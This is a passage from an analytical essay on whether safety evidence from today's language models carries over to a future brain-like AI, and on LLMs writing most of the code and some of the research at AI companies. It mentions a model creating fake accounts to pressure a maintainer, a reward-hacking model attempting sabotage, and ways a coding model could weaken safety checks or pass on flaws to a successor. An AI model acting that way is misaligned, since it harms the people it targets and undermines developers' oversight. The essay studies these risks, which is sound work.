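
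He argues that LLMs are harmless because they can't plan in this way, but that this also limits what they can achieve, so removing the limit would make them unsafe. In his scenario, a researcher correctly concludes that current systems are safe, then makes a small design change that lets the system plan. The researcher still thinks of it as a safe LLM and scales it up.

In the comments, Ruthenis conceded that his title might have gone too far, and that current training does provide evidence about how rewards and training methods shape a system. Some commenters thought LLM agents might automate research while doing all their serious planning in words that people could read. One put the chance of this at about 15 per cent, and another thought it was much higher. If that happens, we could learn a lot about the systems that matter by studying today's models.

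Some of his predictions now look wrong. He wrote in 2023 that developers could scale LLMs a thousandfold without giving them agency, and that LLMs would not produce stellar scientific discoveries. By late 2026, an Anthropic model had refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years, and another had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. He had acknowledged that LLMs with extra components might go beyond these limits, and today's agents have many such components. Still, the leading models are now closer to the systems he feared, which makes evidence about them more relevant to AGI but less reassuring.

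His argument works better for findings that depend on learning from text. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, they seem to have brought out a villainous character that the model had learned from stories. A robot that learned only from its own experience would have no such character to bring out. But it could still learn to exploit a faulty score, as any system rewarded for high scores can.

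### What could pass on without shared weights

Data centres would matter even if Byrnes is right that the new design would need little computing. He expects enough chips to exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, mostly because companies will have bought them for other purposes. A small group could invent AGI without the industry's help, but commercial investment would determine how many copies could run in the first month. If the design needed a lot of computing to train, versions that relied on matrix multiplication would also have an advantage on existing chips.

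Training data could affect the new system's beliefs more than its goals. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn from people much as people learn from one another. If it read the web, it would find a lot of chatbot writing and might get a distorted idea of what people like. Whether it cared about pleasing them would depend on the drives its engineers built in.

Existing tests would put a new design at a disadvantage at first. Byrnes points out that it will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something that LLMs can't. A company that compared it with an LLM on coding tasks might abandon it too early, or spend years teaching it what LLMs already do well.

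Today's safety tests might not work at all on a new design. Developers usually test a fixed set of weights before releasing them. A system that keeps learning might not understand something during the test but work it out a week later. If it also planned with lists of numbers, developers would have no written reasoning to check for bad plans.

Laws written for LLMs might also fail to cover the new design. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes's design would need about a five-hundredth of that. He expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train such a system, and doubts that governments could regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are trying to replace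 LLMs, because they can say that they dislike LLMs too.

The most direct way for a new design to inherit commercial objectives is for a company to choose them again, which could happen even if nothing from the old model survived. If Alexander is right, an existing AI company will scale up the design, and that company will probably already have hundreds of millions of users and a system for collecting their ratings. Applying those ratings to the new system would be easy and profitable, so the company would have the same incentives as before.

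### Language models that build AI

Coding is one of the AI abilities companies have most wanted to sell, and they now use their coding models to develop new AI. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's updated share prospectus that Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code by September. Google said in April that AI generated three quarters of its new code, up from half the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

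In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Part of this jump may come from how Anthropic measured it, since a few people running many agents can raise the average without changing what the typical engineer does.

More code doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for computers to run the experiments. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought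 the true figure was somewhat lower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR doubts that surveys like this give well-calibrated answers. METR also warns that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Claude can now do some of the research too. In one project, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100 per cent meant doing as well as if the strong model had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents reached 97 per cent using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

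The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. This isn't a fair comparison of people and AI, because the company had picked moments when the person had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

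None of these results shows that an LLM could invent a new kind of AI. Anthropic says ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only in the way search engines and software libraries do. The proof that refuted two long-held assumptions in computer science suggests he underestimates LLMs, although a proof is much easier to check than an idea for a new kind of AI.

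### How a builder could influence its successor

Most code doesn't reflect the dispositions of whoever wrote it. If a flattering LLM writes a correct program for multiplying matrices, a new AI that runs on it won't become a flatterer as a result. Some parts matter much more because they set the rewards, select the training data or determine which version is best.

An LLM could affect the new system through accidental mistakes in those parts. Suppose it writes 10,000 training tasks and 2 per cent of them have tests that can be fooled. Cheating would then earn a reward on 200 tasks, and the new system could learn to cheat even if its design is completely different from the LLM's.

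A new system could also inherit flaws through grading. If an LLM judges the system's answers and scores flattering ones higher, the system may learn to flatter. Anthropic already uses Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeeded and to review every proposed change to its code. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a model reviewing its own code may miss the same mistakes it missed when writing it.

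A model with its own goals might deliberately try to pass them on to a new design. This would be hard, because human engineers don't yet know what code would make a brain-like AI care about a particular thing, and the model would face the same problem. Sabotage would be much easier, because a model could weaken a safety check without giving another system its goals. The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment sometimes attempted sabotage.

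People still choose the research directions at Anthropic. According to Europa Press, the company said in its prospectus that AI might "imminently" speed up its progress enough to meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. It also said it didn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight. This is the company's expectation, and a competitor might be willing to take the risk.

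Oversight gets harder as the amount of code grows. An engineer who once had time to read all the new code could read only about 2 per cent of it after a 45-fold increase. That might still be enough to cover all the code that sets the rewards and selects the data, if those parts are small and people can identify them.
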